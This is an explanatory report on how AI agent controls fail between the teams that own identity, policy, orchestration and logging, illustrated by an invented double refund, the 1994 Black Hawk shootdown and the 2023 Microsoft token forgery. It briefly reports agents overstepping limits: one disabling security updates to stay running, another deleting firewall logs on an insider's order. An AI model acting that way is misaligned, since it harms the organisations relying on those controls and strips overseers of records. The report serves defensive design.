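# How AI agent controls fail between the teams that own them

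## The four layers that control an AI agent and the teams that own them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and takes actions through software tools. A program that pays a shop's refunds is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the refund rules is not. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and run parts of their own computer systems, and they usually apply several controls to each agent. One control identifies the agent, one decides what it may do, one runs its steps and one records them. These controls often belong to different teams, and sometimes to different companies. A failure can therefore occur between two controls even when each works as its owner intended.

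*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the program plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. The language model does the planning. The software around it, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Nobody writes out the sequence of actions in advance, so the controls have to work for any action the agent might take next.

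There is no standard way to divide those controls. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, includes access limits, human approvals and logging among the core components of an agent, alongside the model and its tools. This report uses four layers, which match how companies tend to divide the work.

### What each layer does

The identity layer establishes who or what is making a request and issues its credentials. The usual credential is a token, a digital pass that a program shows to prove its identity or permission. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, proposes building on OAuth, an existing standard for issuing such tokens. To issue a useful token, the identity layer needs information from elsewhere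 about which agent is running, on whose behalf, and what the rules let it do. Many companies instead give the agent a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, and let several programs share it. A 2026 essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly compares this to a whole department using one badge to enter the building.

The policy layer holds the rules, approvals and permission checks that decide whether a request may go ahead. It takes the name on the token from the identity layer and the details of the proposed action from the software that runs the agent. A company can write "do not use the payments tool" into the agent's instructions, or it can block the tool so that the agent's call fails. IMDA recommends the block, especially for riskier actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies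 from four other countries, warns against checking permissions only once, when the system starts. An attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision long after it stopped being justified.

The orchestration layer is the software that breaks an agent's task into steps, calls tools, retries failed calls and passes work between agents. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes it as the place where identities, permissions, approvals and records come together while the agent runs. According to the same paper, this layer can apply only the rules it can check with the information available at that moment, though people often mistake it for the whole safeguard. For example, it can't enforce a rule that only customers in good standing may have refunds unless another system supplies the customer's standing.

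The logging layer contains the records of what the agent did and the alerts and reviews that people build on them. It depends on the other three layers more than they depend on it, because the name in each entry comes from the identity layer, the decision from the policy layer and the step from the orchestration layer. If the identity layer issued a shared name, the log will record that shared name. Booth and colleagues therefore want each action tied both to the agent and to the person it acts for. A delegation chain is the full record of those ties, from the person who gave an order through each agent to the final action.

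An identity and access team typically owns the first layer, security or compliance the second, a product or platform team the third, and security operations, the group that watches for attacks, the fourth. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* (Goli, 2026) gives nearly the same list, except that a "risk owner" holds the authorization rules. Goli is an engineer at the bank Capital One, and the list is an illustration, not a count.

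The best available count is messier. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran in January 2026. It asked 228 IT and security professionals who mainly decides how agents log in and gain access:

| Primary owner of agent identity and access | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Security | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 21% |
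| IT | 19% |
| Identity and access team | 9% |
| No clear owner | 9% |

So respondents named the specialist identity team, the expected owner, only as often as they named nobody. In the same survey, 43% said their agents used shared service accounts, and only 32% could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. These percentages are rough, because Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey, helped write the questions and gains if the answers look alarming. The finding that ownership is spread across teams is easier to believe, because it matches what practitioners describe from inside companies.

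### A refund paid twice

The following case is invented. A customer tells a shop's support agent that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund of $180.

1. The agent needs a credential. The identity layer checks that the request comes from one of the shop's own programs and issues a token in the name of "support-service", an account that all the shop's support agents share. Its specification asks for no more than that.
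2. The policy layer compares the proposed refund with its rule, which lets this account refund up to $200 per call without a human approval. The refund is $180, so the call may proceed.
3. The orchestration layer sends the call to the payment service and waits ten seconds. The payment service makes the refund, but its reply arrives late. The specification for a late reply is to try once more, so the orchestrator sends the call again. The policy layer checks the second call, finds $180 again and allows it again. Nothing in the second call marks it as a repeat, and the payment service pays a second time.
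4. The logging layer records the time, amount and account of every call, as its specification requires. It now holds two accurate entries under "support-service". Its alerts respond to calls that the policy layer refuses, and the policy layer refused none.

The customer received $360, although the shop's managers believed that no agent could refund more than $200 without a person's approval. Nobody broke a rule. The $200 limit applied to each call, so with one retry an agent could refund up to $400 per request, and with three retries it could refund $800. The policy team could not tell the limit per request from its own rule, because the platform team controlled the number of retries.

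A payments engineer would be partly right to call the orchestrator badly built, since the standard remedy is to attach a unique number to each request so that the receiving service can recognize a repeat and discard it. But the platform team wrote one retry rule for every tool, and for most tools, such as looking up an order, a second call does no harm. The rule becomes dangerous only when combined with a tool that moves money and a limit that counts calls. The policy team could also have prevented the loss by capping refunds per order.

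The log makes the error harder to investigate, because a reviewer who finds the two entries cannot tell whether one agent acted twice or two agents acted once each, or which conversation led to either payment. Another O'Reilly essay from 2026, whose author had reviewed agent designs at roughly two dozen organizations, describes an imaginary refund agent that pays $1,800 against a $200 limit because the limit existed only as text and no system enforced it. In the meeting afterward, the builders say that the agent followed the policy, the people who wrote the policy say that they did not foresee the input, and the platform's operators say that they are not responsible for the account's behavior. The shop's limit was enforced correctly on both calls, which makes the shop's failure harder to find in advance.

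### What counts as a seam

A seam is a point where a control works only if two layers with different owners are compatible. If one team owned both the refund limit and the retry rule, it would still have to make them agree, but one person could see and change both. The four layers form six pairs, each of which is a seam if its layers have different owners, and the refund involves all six.

| Connection | What the two owners must agree on | In the refund example |
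|---|---|---|
| Identity and policy | Whose permissions the rule tests | The rule tests the shared account, so it cannot limit one agent or one customer |
| Identity and orchestration | Which task a token covers | The same token serves the first call and the retry |
| Identity and logging | Which name goes into the record | The record names only the account |
| Policy and orchestration | What counts as one action | The limit counts calls, while the customer made one request |
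| Policy and logging | Which permitted actions deserve an alert | Two permitted refunds raise none |
| Orchestration and logging | How a retry appears in the record | The retry looks like a new refund |

Only the failure at the fourth of these connections, between policy and orchestration, directly allowed the second payment to go out. The failures at the others removed chances to prevent, notice or explain it.

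Companies can overlook such connections because software managers assign risk by component, as Iyer (2026) points out in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*. The team that owns a piece of software owns its failures, but a connection between two components has no owner unless somebody names one. Iyer modeled several kinds of team, scored each against a set of failure scenarios, and found that the most serious and least covered failures were at the boundaries between teams. These results come from models, not observations of real teams, and they depend on the premise that teams running agents have no named owner for those boundaries. When Iyer reversed that premise, the main finding no longer held. The exercise shows what follows if nobody owns the boundaries, but not how many companies are in that position.

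Iyer's real-world example of a boundary failure, Australia's Robodebt scheme, did not involve a language model. An automated debt-recovery system treated an averaged estimate of people's income as their actual income, and the government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. Even a correctly calculated average is the wrong input for a system that needs an exact figure.

Not every failure of an agent's controls is a seam failure. If a programmer on the policy team had typed the limit as $2,000, the fault would be inside one layer, and the team could find it alone by comparing the software with its own written rule. An agent can also misbehave within its permissions while every control and connection works correctly. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much of the time as possible and switches off security updates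 because they require a restart. A company would try to fix this by changing the agent's goal or training, or by narrowing its permissions.

The categories can overlap in a single incident. In another of the directorate's scenarios, a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad power to change files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The directorate classifies this under the agent's behavior, and a careful human technician might have refused. But the insider was not among the staff allowed to give such an order, and the system checked only the agent's permissions. That part of the failure lies between identity and policy, and a better-behaved model would have hidden it for longer without fixing it.

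### Why firms divide the layers

The four layers require different specialists, which makes it hard to give them all to one team, even if doing so would prevent failures between teams. The people who know which customers deserve a refund work in the refund business, so security, in the words of the O'Reilly essay on the refund agent, "can enforce policy but can't author it." Few of the people in the refund business could run a token service or investigate an intrusion. Most firms had also split this work among departments long before they had agents, and software tends to copy the structure of the organization that builds it, which engineers call Conway's law.

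Some of the division is deliberate. Separation of duties, an old accounting rule, requires different people to approve and make a payment, so that theft takes two people. The same reasoning applies to agents. The O'Reilly essay that likens shared accounts to a shared badge argues that an agent must not keep its own records, because an attacker who has taken over the agent could make it write a confident but false log. (Its author works for Redpanda, which sells software in this area, but the argument does not depend on the product.) A single team that controlled the rules, the agent and the log could make a mistake in all three that no one else was in a position to catch. Merging the layers would close some of the gaps between teams but remove this protection.

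Companies also buy much of this technology from vendors. One firm may supply the language model, another the platform that runs the agent, and others the tools it calls. The buyer then owns only part of a layer and cannot inspect the rest. The drug company MSD told IMDA that each outside platform may have tested its agents within its own products, but perhaps not the actions that cross from one platform to another. MSD therefore confines each vendor's agents to that vendor's own system by default. This removes a set of connections between platforms, along with any useful work that would have relied on them.

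### Three theories and six incidents

Researchers studied failures of this kind long before language models existed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system and sees particular danger where two controllers' responsibilities meet or overlap. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are normal in systems whose parts affect each other in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one part's failure quickly reaches the others. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's ordinary structure keeps knowledge from the people who need it, even when no one is hiding it.

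This report tests these ideas against six incidents. Two were chosen because they show a theory most clearly: the 1994 shootdown of two American Black Hawk helicopters by their own side, and the November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare. Three involve AI agents or AI tools: the theft of data through the Drift chat tool in 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The sixth, the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, depended on a token check that was missed between two teams. All six are failures that left enough public evidence to trace what happened between the owners. Controls split between teams rarely leave such a record when they work, so these incidents cannot show how often such controls fail, or whether controls with a single owner would have done better.

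## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: separate commands and mismatched identity codes

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots had mistaken them for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew. The weather was clear and the pilots were experienced. Electronic identification, a daily flight order, strict rules about firing and an airborne control aircraft all existed to prevent this mistake.

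An Air Force accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses in six weeks. GAO, the US government's audit office, later reviewed the board's work and interviewed more than 160 people. Its report, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), corrected the board on several points.

### Who controlled which aircraft

The United States and its allies began Operation Provide Comfort in 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. They set up a no-fly zone for Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel and patrolled it from Turkey. One task force ran the operation, but its aircraft were split between two commands. The air component, which the Air Force led, commanded the fighters and the AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracked and directed air traffic. The Army's Military Coordination Center commanded the Black Hawks, which carried people and supplies to Kurdish towns. The air component could direct the helicopters'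 movements inside the zone but could not assign their missions. The two chains of command met only at the task force commander.

That morning the Black Hawks checked in with the AWACS, entered the zone and landed at Zakhu, near the Turkish border. Half an hour later they reported that they were leaving for Irbil, deep inside the zone. About an hour after the helicopters first entered the zone, the F-15s entered with orders to search for hostile aircraft before the day's other flights arrived. Two minutes later the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow-moving contact. He queried it electronically, got no valid reply and reported it to the AWACS. A controller answered that he had nothing at that location. When the pilot reported it again, a controller confirmed a radar return but did not mention that it might be friendly.

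Each pilot then flew past once to look. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds, decided that he saw Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman, who had looked for two or three seconds, replied "tally two". He later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile.

### The identification codes

Coalition aircraft carried transponders, devices that answer a radio query with a code. For Mode I, one of several transponder modes, the operation used code 42 in Turkey and 52 inside the no-fly zone. The air component published the codes and assumed crews followed them. The F-15 pilots switched to 52 as they entered the zone, but the Black Hawk pilots stayed on 42. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO they routinely did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

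The code mismatch was real and put the helicopters at risk, but it probably does not explain why the F-15s reported no replies. The board's president treated it as the reason they received no Mode I reply, but GAO disagreed. An Air Force analysis had found that, with the settings the lead pilot described for some of his queries, his display should have shown any reply in Mode I or Mode II, whatever the code. The helicopters were also sending the correct code in Mode II, which identifies individual aircraft, and the AWACS was receiving their replies in both modes.

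The lead pilot received a friendly reply on Mode IV, an encrypted signal, for about a second and then nothing. He attributed the reply to a system fault. Neither the board nor GAO could establish why the signal failed. In his formal opinion, which GAO reprinted, the board's president listed several possible causes, including mountains blocking the signal and two helicopters answering on the same code at once.

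The Airspace Control Order, the air component's standing rules for the zone, made Modes II and IV the main means of identifying friendly aircraft. In his preflight briefing, the lead pilot chose Modes I and IV instead. His plan therefore included Mode I, the only mode in which the two services were using different codes, and left out Mode II, in which the helicopters' code was correct.

### The daily flight order

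The air component's staff issued a daily flight order so that pilots knew who else would be flying and when. It listed the Black Hawk flights only "as required", because the Army changed their missions from day to day. The Army center sent a weekly helicopter schedule, but *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes it as too incomplete for planning. Daily updates came too late for the next day's order, and there was no procedure for passing them to the air component. The helicopter unit had sent nobody to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. A 1991 reorganization had abolished the job of coordinating the two staffs, and nobody took over the work.

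The F-15 pilots also had reason to think no friendly aircraft were in the zone, because the Airspace Control Order barred allied aircraft from entering until the fighters had searched it. The Black Hawks had an official exception because they flew to Zakhu so often, but no one had told the fighter pilots about it.

F-16 fighter pilots received the helicopter schedules. They sometimes flew low enough to meet a Black Hawk, so their squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the schedules. The F-15s never flew such missions, and their squadron's leader had not asked for them. The task force commander, who flew F-16s himself, saw the helicopter times in his own briefings and assumed that every squadron had them. He had also ridden in the Black Hawks and thought that the AWACS was tracking them well. These experiences misled him because they came from parts of the operation where the coordination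 worked.

### The radios

The Black Hawks stayed on the frequency for aircraft traveling to and from the zone, while the F-15s switched to the one for aircraft inside it. This was partly deliberate. The fighters had new anti-jamming radios that the helicopters lacked, and the task force commander testified that his staff had presented the helicopters' use of the travel frequency as a safety measure.

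The measure would have needed a matching instruction to the F-15 pilots. The Airspace Control Order told them to turn off their radios' anti-jamming mode when they spoke to various older aircraft, but the list left out the Black Hawks. Even on a shared frequency, the two crews could not have talked unless an F-15 pilot had thought to change modes, and the AWACS crew was the only link between them.

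Leveson and colleagues cite testimony, taken from a book by a victim's mother, in which some helicopter pilots said they had complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking their radars onto Black Hawks too often. The helicopter pilots said they had also asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. Commanders installed compatible radios after the shootdown.

### The handover between controllers

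Inside the AWACS, an enroute controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another controller handled those within it. The enroute controller was supposed to hand over each aircraft at the border, but by custom he kept the helicopters. They usually flew only a few miles into the zone and soon left, and Leveson and colleagues suggest that two handovers for such a short visit had come to seem wasteful. No written procedure covered helicopters. The custom was the same when the two men sat side by side, which weakens the explanation that the handover was missed because a broken terminal had disrupted their usual conversation.

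The enroute controller thought the Black Hawks were still near the border. Their pilots had given their destination by its code name, "Lima", but he did not know which town it meant and did not look it up. After the accident he found the list of code names in another section of the aircraft. Nobody told the zone controller that the helicopters were in his area.

Then the helicopters flew among mountains, their signals faded, and the letter H that marked them disappeared from the controllers' screens. A surveillance officer had tried to ask the senior director about the loose symbol by putting an arrow on his screen, but the senior director did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. At his court-martial, he explained that the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed, and that commanders on the ground saw the same display live. The crew did not want to send them a position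 it could not confirm, so it removed the symbol, which had also reminded the crew that friendly helicopters were in the area.

This was the crew's first day working together. The rules required two full simulator sessions, but the crew had completed only one, with some members missing. The task force had put experienced staff aboard to help newcomers with local practice, but one was taking a break in the galley and another was asleep.

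### The officer who could have stopped the attack

The rules of engagement, which set out when a pilot could fire, were meant to slow down any confrontation. The Airspace Control Order required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to an air component officer aboard the AWACS, who could call off the intercept. The F-15 pilots did not report to him. He overheard them say they were going to make a visual identification, but he did not think they had committed to an attack, and he was considering whether the contact was bait for an Iraqi trap. He testified that he was surprised by how quickly events then unfolded.

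Each side had some reason to wait for the other. The officer expected the pilots to ask for guidance. The board thought the pilots could reasonably believe that he was listening and would object if he saw a problem, so it did not treat their failure to report as a significant cause.

The board also cited testimony from a general who had formerly commanded the air component that this officer had no power to decide anything. GAO found that the general was wrong. The officer had written authority to stop an attack, and another officer in the same post had used it about a week earlier to order F-15s to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. The pilots ignored several of his calls before obeying, and the air component's director of operations then told the F-15 unit's representative that the officer's word was final. The general did not know about this authority, although he had recently held command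 in the operation.

### Boundary areas, overlap areas and safety as control

Jacques Leplat, a French work psychologist, looked for accidents where people's responsibilities meet. Nancy Leveson adopted two of his categories in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. A boundary area lies next to two controllers' remits, and neither clearly controls it. In one satellite launch, for example, the rocket failed because of bad data on a software load tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because each test group thought another group was doing it. In an overlap area, two controllers must cooperate on a task or both influence the same object. In 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany after one crew followed an automatic warning system and the other followed conflicting advice from a ground controller.

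The Black Hawks usually flew along the edge of the no-fly zone, where handling procedures were vague. Responsibilities also overlapped within the AWACS crew. The surveillance officer thought she had to identify aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the zone controller believed the surveillance officer was also identifying them north of it. Air Force regulations made her responsible for unknown aircraft throughout the zone, but in practice each person thought someone else was responsible for the helicopters.

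Leveson repeats a figure from Leplat, who cited a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred where activities overlapped, although those areas were a small percentage of the total. The figure is suggestive, but it has passed through two authors and comes from one industry. It also compares incidents with a count of areas, so a few busy areas could produce most of a plant's incidents simply because most of the difficult work happens there.

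Leveson's wider theory is called STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats safety as a problem of control, like keeping a room at a set temperature. An accident happens when the people and devices in charge fail to enforce a safety constraint, such as "do not fire at friendly aircraft". An analyst draws the hierarchy of control, writes down the constraint that each level had to enforce and asks why it did not. Every controller has some picture of the situation, gives commands based on it and corrects it with feedback. Control can fail because the picture is wrong, the command is missing, the feedback is late or absent, or two controllers do not coordinate. (Engineers also use the model to look for hazards before an accident.)

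The enroute controller was supposed to prevent pilots from misidentifying aircraft. He believed the helicopters were near the border, and the radar symbol that might have corrected him had disappeared. He did not warn the F-15s. At the level above him, Leveson and colleagues find that commanders had set no handover procedure for helicopters and did not check how crews were handling helicopters. They also point to "asynchronous evolution", in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. The fighters got new radios while the helicopters kept their old ones. The task force changed its structure in 1991, but its operations plan still described the old one.

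STAMP organizes this evidence well, but the shootdown is a weak test of the model. Leveson and colleagues chose the case to evaluate a model Leveson had invented, and they already knew the outcome. STAMP also leads analysts to look for a contribution to the accident at every level, and in a large organization they will nearly always find one. An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 mistakes in this accident, and a list that long can't show which of them mattered.

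### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, argued in *Friendly Fire* that a well-trained force had come to work this way through what he called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure." Each unit adjusts the common rules to suit its own work. The changes save time and do no harm while the units have little contact. But when they have to work closely together on an unusual day, each unit expects the others to follow rules that those units gave up long ago.

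Drift explains the missing handover very well. The custom was sensible as long as the helicopters stayed near the border, but failed on a day when they flew to Irbil. Drift also fits the Black Hawk crews' use of code 42, and perhaps some aircrews' understanding of the rules of engagement, which the board found had become "over-simplified".

Drift doesn't explain everything. The radio list was faulty, so a pilot who followed it still could not have reached a Black Hawk. The helicopters' early entry was an official exception, and "as required" was the official entry in the flight order. In these cases the written rules themselves didn't fit together, which Leveson's account handles better than the idea that people drifted from sound rules. But drift is more specific, since it predicts that a gap will grow during quiet periods and in places where units rarely meet.

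Snook concluded that everyone had behaved as theory would predict, and he called the shootdown a normal accident in a highly reliable organization. His description borrows from Perrow and from a school of researchers who study how organizations such as aircraft carriers avoid disasters. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

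The accounts also share sources, so agreement among them may not be independent confirmation. Leveson's book relies on the board's report, GAO's review and Snook. *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort* (Ladkin and Stuphorn, 2004) compares Snook's causal analysis with a new one, but the new one starts from the board's executive summary.

### Did the pilots and controllers simply make mistakes?

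An Air Force task force of more than 120 people concluded that the shootdown did not indicate a larger problem in the service. It found that two crew failures had contributed: the AWACS crew had not given the pilots an accurate picture, and the pilots had misidentified their target.

Gaps between commands cannot be the whole explanation, because they had existed for a long time and the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone and threatened nobody. The mission director told GAO that the F-15s could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refueled and returned before the helicopters left the no-fly zone. The wingman admitted that the F-15 pilots should have made another pass. The task force commander suspected that they had hurried because of rivalry with the F-16s, which had the operation's only kill.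 Two more F-16s were due within 15 minutes.

Drift is also a poor excuse for the failure to report. The director of operations had restated the duty to report at a meeting about a week before the shootdown. The board did not know this, and a lawyer for the board said such reports "may not have been common practice" by then. GAO could not confirm that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at the meeting, but officials said the order was well known among fighter pilots.

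Even so, individual error cannot explain why F-16 pilots knew the helicopters' schedule and F-15 pilots did not, or why everyone had let the F-15 pilots believe they would be first into the zone. More careful pilots might well have saved these two helicopters, but the next F-15 crew would have taken off with the same incomplete flight order. The pilots' haste explains why the accident happened that day, but divided control left few safeguards to stop them from firing after a three-second look. The board's president also included both causes in his chain of events, which began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the misidentification.

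Some details will stay uncertain because the pilots testified under threat of prosecution, the lead pilot described his Mode IV queries differently nine days later, and he had forgotten to turn on his cockpit recorder.

The Air Force directed its punishments at individuals. It investigated 14 officers and court-martialed only the AWACS senior director, whom the court acquitted. After a congressional hearing in 1995, it also barred both pilots from flying duties for three years. The immediate fixes mainly addressed the links between the commands. They required no new theory of accidents, and most were inexpensive. Within a day, commanders began putting helicopter times into the flight order. They also gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, required a spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode IV worked before it entered the zone, and painted white stripes on the rotor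 blades.

The shootdown resembles a failure between an AI agent's control layers in that each check is only as reliable as the information it receives from the others. The two cases differ in what happens when a check fails. An aircraft that could not identify itself became a possible target, while software that cannot identify a requester normally refuses the request, which does little harm. A company usually suffers more harm when its software accepts a credential that it should have rejected. People also operated most of the controls over Iraq, and any of several officers could have asked one more question, whereas a program that checks a token performs only the checks its programmers wrote.

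## The 2023 Microsoft email intrusion: a token check that neither team made

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of senior American officials by presenting forged tokens to Microsoft's servers. The servers verified each token's signature and opened the mailbox without checking whether the signing key was authorized for government accounts. The engineers responsible for Microsoft's token-checking code had left that check to each application's developers, but the email developers thought the code already did it.

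The fullest account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, gathered evidence from 20 organizations, including Microsoft. It attributed the attack to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. The group entered mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The attack came shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

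No AI agent took part, but agents rely on tokens too.

### Signing keys and token validation

When a person logs in to email, an identity service issues a token that names them, and their browser sends it to the mail service. The identity service signs the token with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only someone who holds the private key can make a signature that passes. A mail server can therefore verify a token without contacting the identity service each time, but a thief with the private key can create a token in anybody's name with a valid signature. Microsoft's technical analysis of the attack called this token forgery (Microsoft, 2023).

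A valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular key made the token. The mail service must also check the issuer (the identity system the token comes from) and the scope (the accounts that system's keys are allowed to sign tokens for).

Microsoft had two identity systems. One was more than 20 years old and served people with personal accounts, such as Hotmail. The other, now called Entra, served companies and governments. Microsoft (2023) said in its first public notice of the attack that separate systems issued and managed the two sets of keys, and that each key should have worked only in its own system.

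### How enterprise email came to accept a consumer key

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes the sequence of events. Customers wanted applications that would accept both consumer and enterprise accounts, so in September 2018 Microsoft began publishing both systems' public keys at one shared address. An application that used this address received both sets of keys and had to tell them apart. Microsoft updated its documentation to explain which keys to accept for which accounts.

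Microsoft also supplied a library, a package of code that developers build into their own programs. The library could check a signature, but Microsoft did not extend it to check the issuer and scope. In 2022 the mail system switched to the shared address. Its developers assumed that the library performed complete validation, and they added no check of their own. As a result, enterprise email would accept a token signed with a consumer key.

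| Check on an incoming token | What the library's engineers took on | What the mail developers took on | Who performed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a published Microsoft key produce this signature? | Wrote the check into the library | Called the library | The library |
| Did the right identity system issue the token, and may its key vouch for enterprise accounts? | Described the check in the documentation and left it to each application | Nothing, because they assumed the library did it | No one |

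The missing check lay in what Leveson calls a boundary area, and ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal that it was missing. The library worked as its engineers intended, and the mail system admitted legitimate users because their tokens came from the right identity system. To find the fault, someone would have had to sign a token with a consumer key and try it on an enterprise mailbox. Neither team had an obvious reason to do that if it believed the other was handling the check.

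The arrangement relied on every team that built an application to write the same check correctly. According to the Board, Microsoft used a variety of libraries to verify tokens, which made uniform validation harder, and the stolen key could also have opened other applications that validated tokens badly, including some that belonged to outside companies. For these reasons, the Board puts more weight on Microsoft's failure to update its libraries than on the mail developers' mistake, although it is fair to say that the developers should have read the documentation. Microsoft responded by adding the missing check to the library.

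Microsoft is the only source for what the developers assumed. The Board's description of the flaw also relies on a meeting with the company, so it does not independently confirm Microsoft's account of those assumptions.

### A seven-year-old key

The missing check would have been harmless if nobody had stolen a consumer signing key. The stolen key dated from 2016. Companies normally replace, or "rotate", signing keys on a schedule so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated rotation for its enterprise system and intended to do the same for its consumer system, but had not by 2023. Staff rotated the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently.

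In 2021 Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether after a major cloud outage that it linked to the manual rotation process. It had no automatic system to alert the responsible teams to old keys. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key that March, but difficulties in strengthening the consumer key systems delayed its removal. By 2023 the key was no longer supposed to sign new tokens, and Microsoft described it as "inactive", but the company's servers still accepted tokens signed with it.

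The decision to stop was understandable because a failed rotation cuts off customers at once, while an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it. The Board nevertheless called the halt and the low priority given to automation a troubling example of Microsoft's decision-making. It concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating by hand, finished the automation or set up an alert for aging keys. This was mainly a failure to maintain one control, and clearer agreement between the library's engineers and the mail developers would not have fixed it.

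Even regular rotation might not have prevented the attack, because nobody has established when the hackers got the key or whether they could have taken a newer one. The Board also noted that Microsoft had not ruled out the theft of other keys.

### How the key was stolen

On September 6, 2023, announcing the end of its technical investigation, Microsoft reported that the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that a file recording the crashed program's state had accidentally included the key. Engineers then moved the file to a debugging area on the corporate network, which the hackers could reach through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable explanation.

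Microsoft had never found such a file with the key in it. It told the Board in November 2023 that it had realized soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly about its plans. Microsoft had earlier told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed the company had found and fixed the flaw could not judge their own risk.

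The corrected post keeps a less specific version of the theory, in which operational errors let the key out of the secure area and the hackers then found it through the engineer's account. The engineer had joined Microsoft when it bought Affirmed Networks, a networking company, in 2020. Microsoft believes the hackers had already compromised the engineer's device when the company issued the corporate credentials that let the device into its network, but it has no direct evidence that this led them to the key. How the hackers obtained the key remains unknown, and *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report on Microsoft's security program, still refers only to suspected routes.

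### The customer who noticed

On June 15, 2023, security staff at the State Department saw unusual access to its mail systems. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to messages in a mailbox. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes the detection to this log and a baseline of normal activity. Staff knew which applications usually opened the department's mail, so an unfamiliar one stood out. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent. The department rated it a moderate event but called Microsoft that day, a Friday.

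At the time, Microsoft provided the log only with a premium license. The State Department had bought one, and few if any of the other victims had. The license alone would not have been enough, because the log is enormous and few organizations examined it closely. The department's staff had built their rules from three years of dealing with suspicious mailbox access.

They could see that something was reading the mail, but only Microsoft could revoke its key or repair its validation code, and it had not noticed the attack. Its investigators first assumed that the hackers were stealing genuine tokens from customers' devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, which did not help the investigation. Microsoft did not establish that the hackers were making their own tokens until June 26, ten days after the State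 Department's call.

From then on, the attackers were easy to identify. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so every request that used an enterprise token signed that way came from them. An alert for this mismatch, which the mail system had failed to reject, would have been almost perfectly reliable, but no one had set one up. According to the Board, Google gives many of its credentials a unique number and records them in a database, so it can recognize one it never issued. A similar record at Microsoft could have exposed the forged tokens without a customer's help.

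Microsoft says that on June 26 it closed a related flaw that let the hackers renew their access, on June 27 it stopped its webmail service from accepting tokens signed with the stolen key, and on June 29 it finished replacing the key. The Board says the key was invalidated earlier, on June 24.

Other victims lacked detailed logs, and a law requiring an organization to keep its logs is little help if its supplier never made them. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that hackers had taken its data two days before, but later logs showed that they had first got in on June 6. Microsoft switched on detailed logging for the department, but this could record only new activity. It had not collected those logs for customers without the premium license, so Commerce could not complete its own assessment of the damage. The British victims also lacked the detailed logs, so the National Cyber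 Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

Microsoft's warnings to individuals also failed in some cases because recipients took them for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he ignored its instructions and changed the password directly. He learned from the FBI that hackers had been in his account.

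### The Board's verdict on Microsoft

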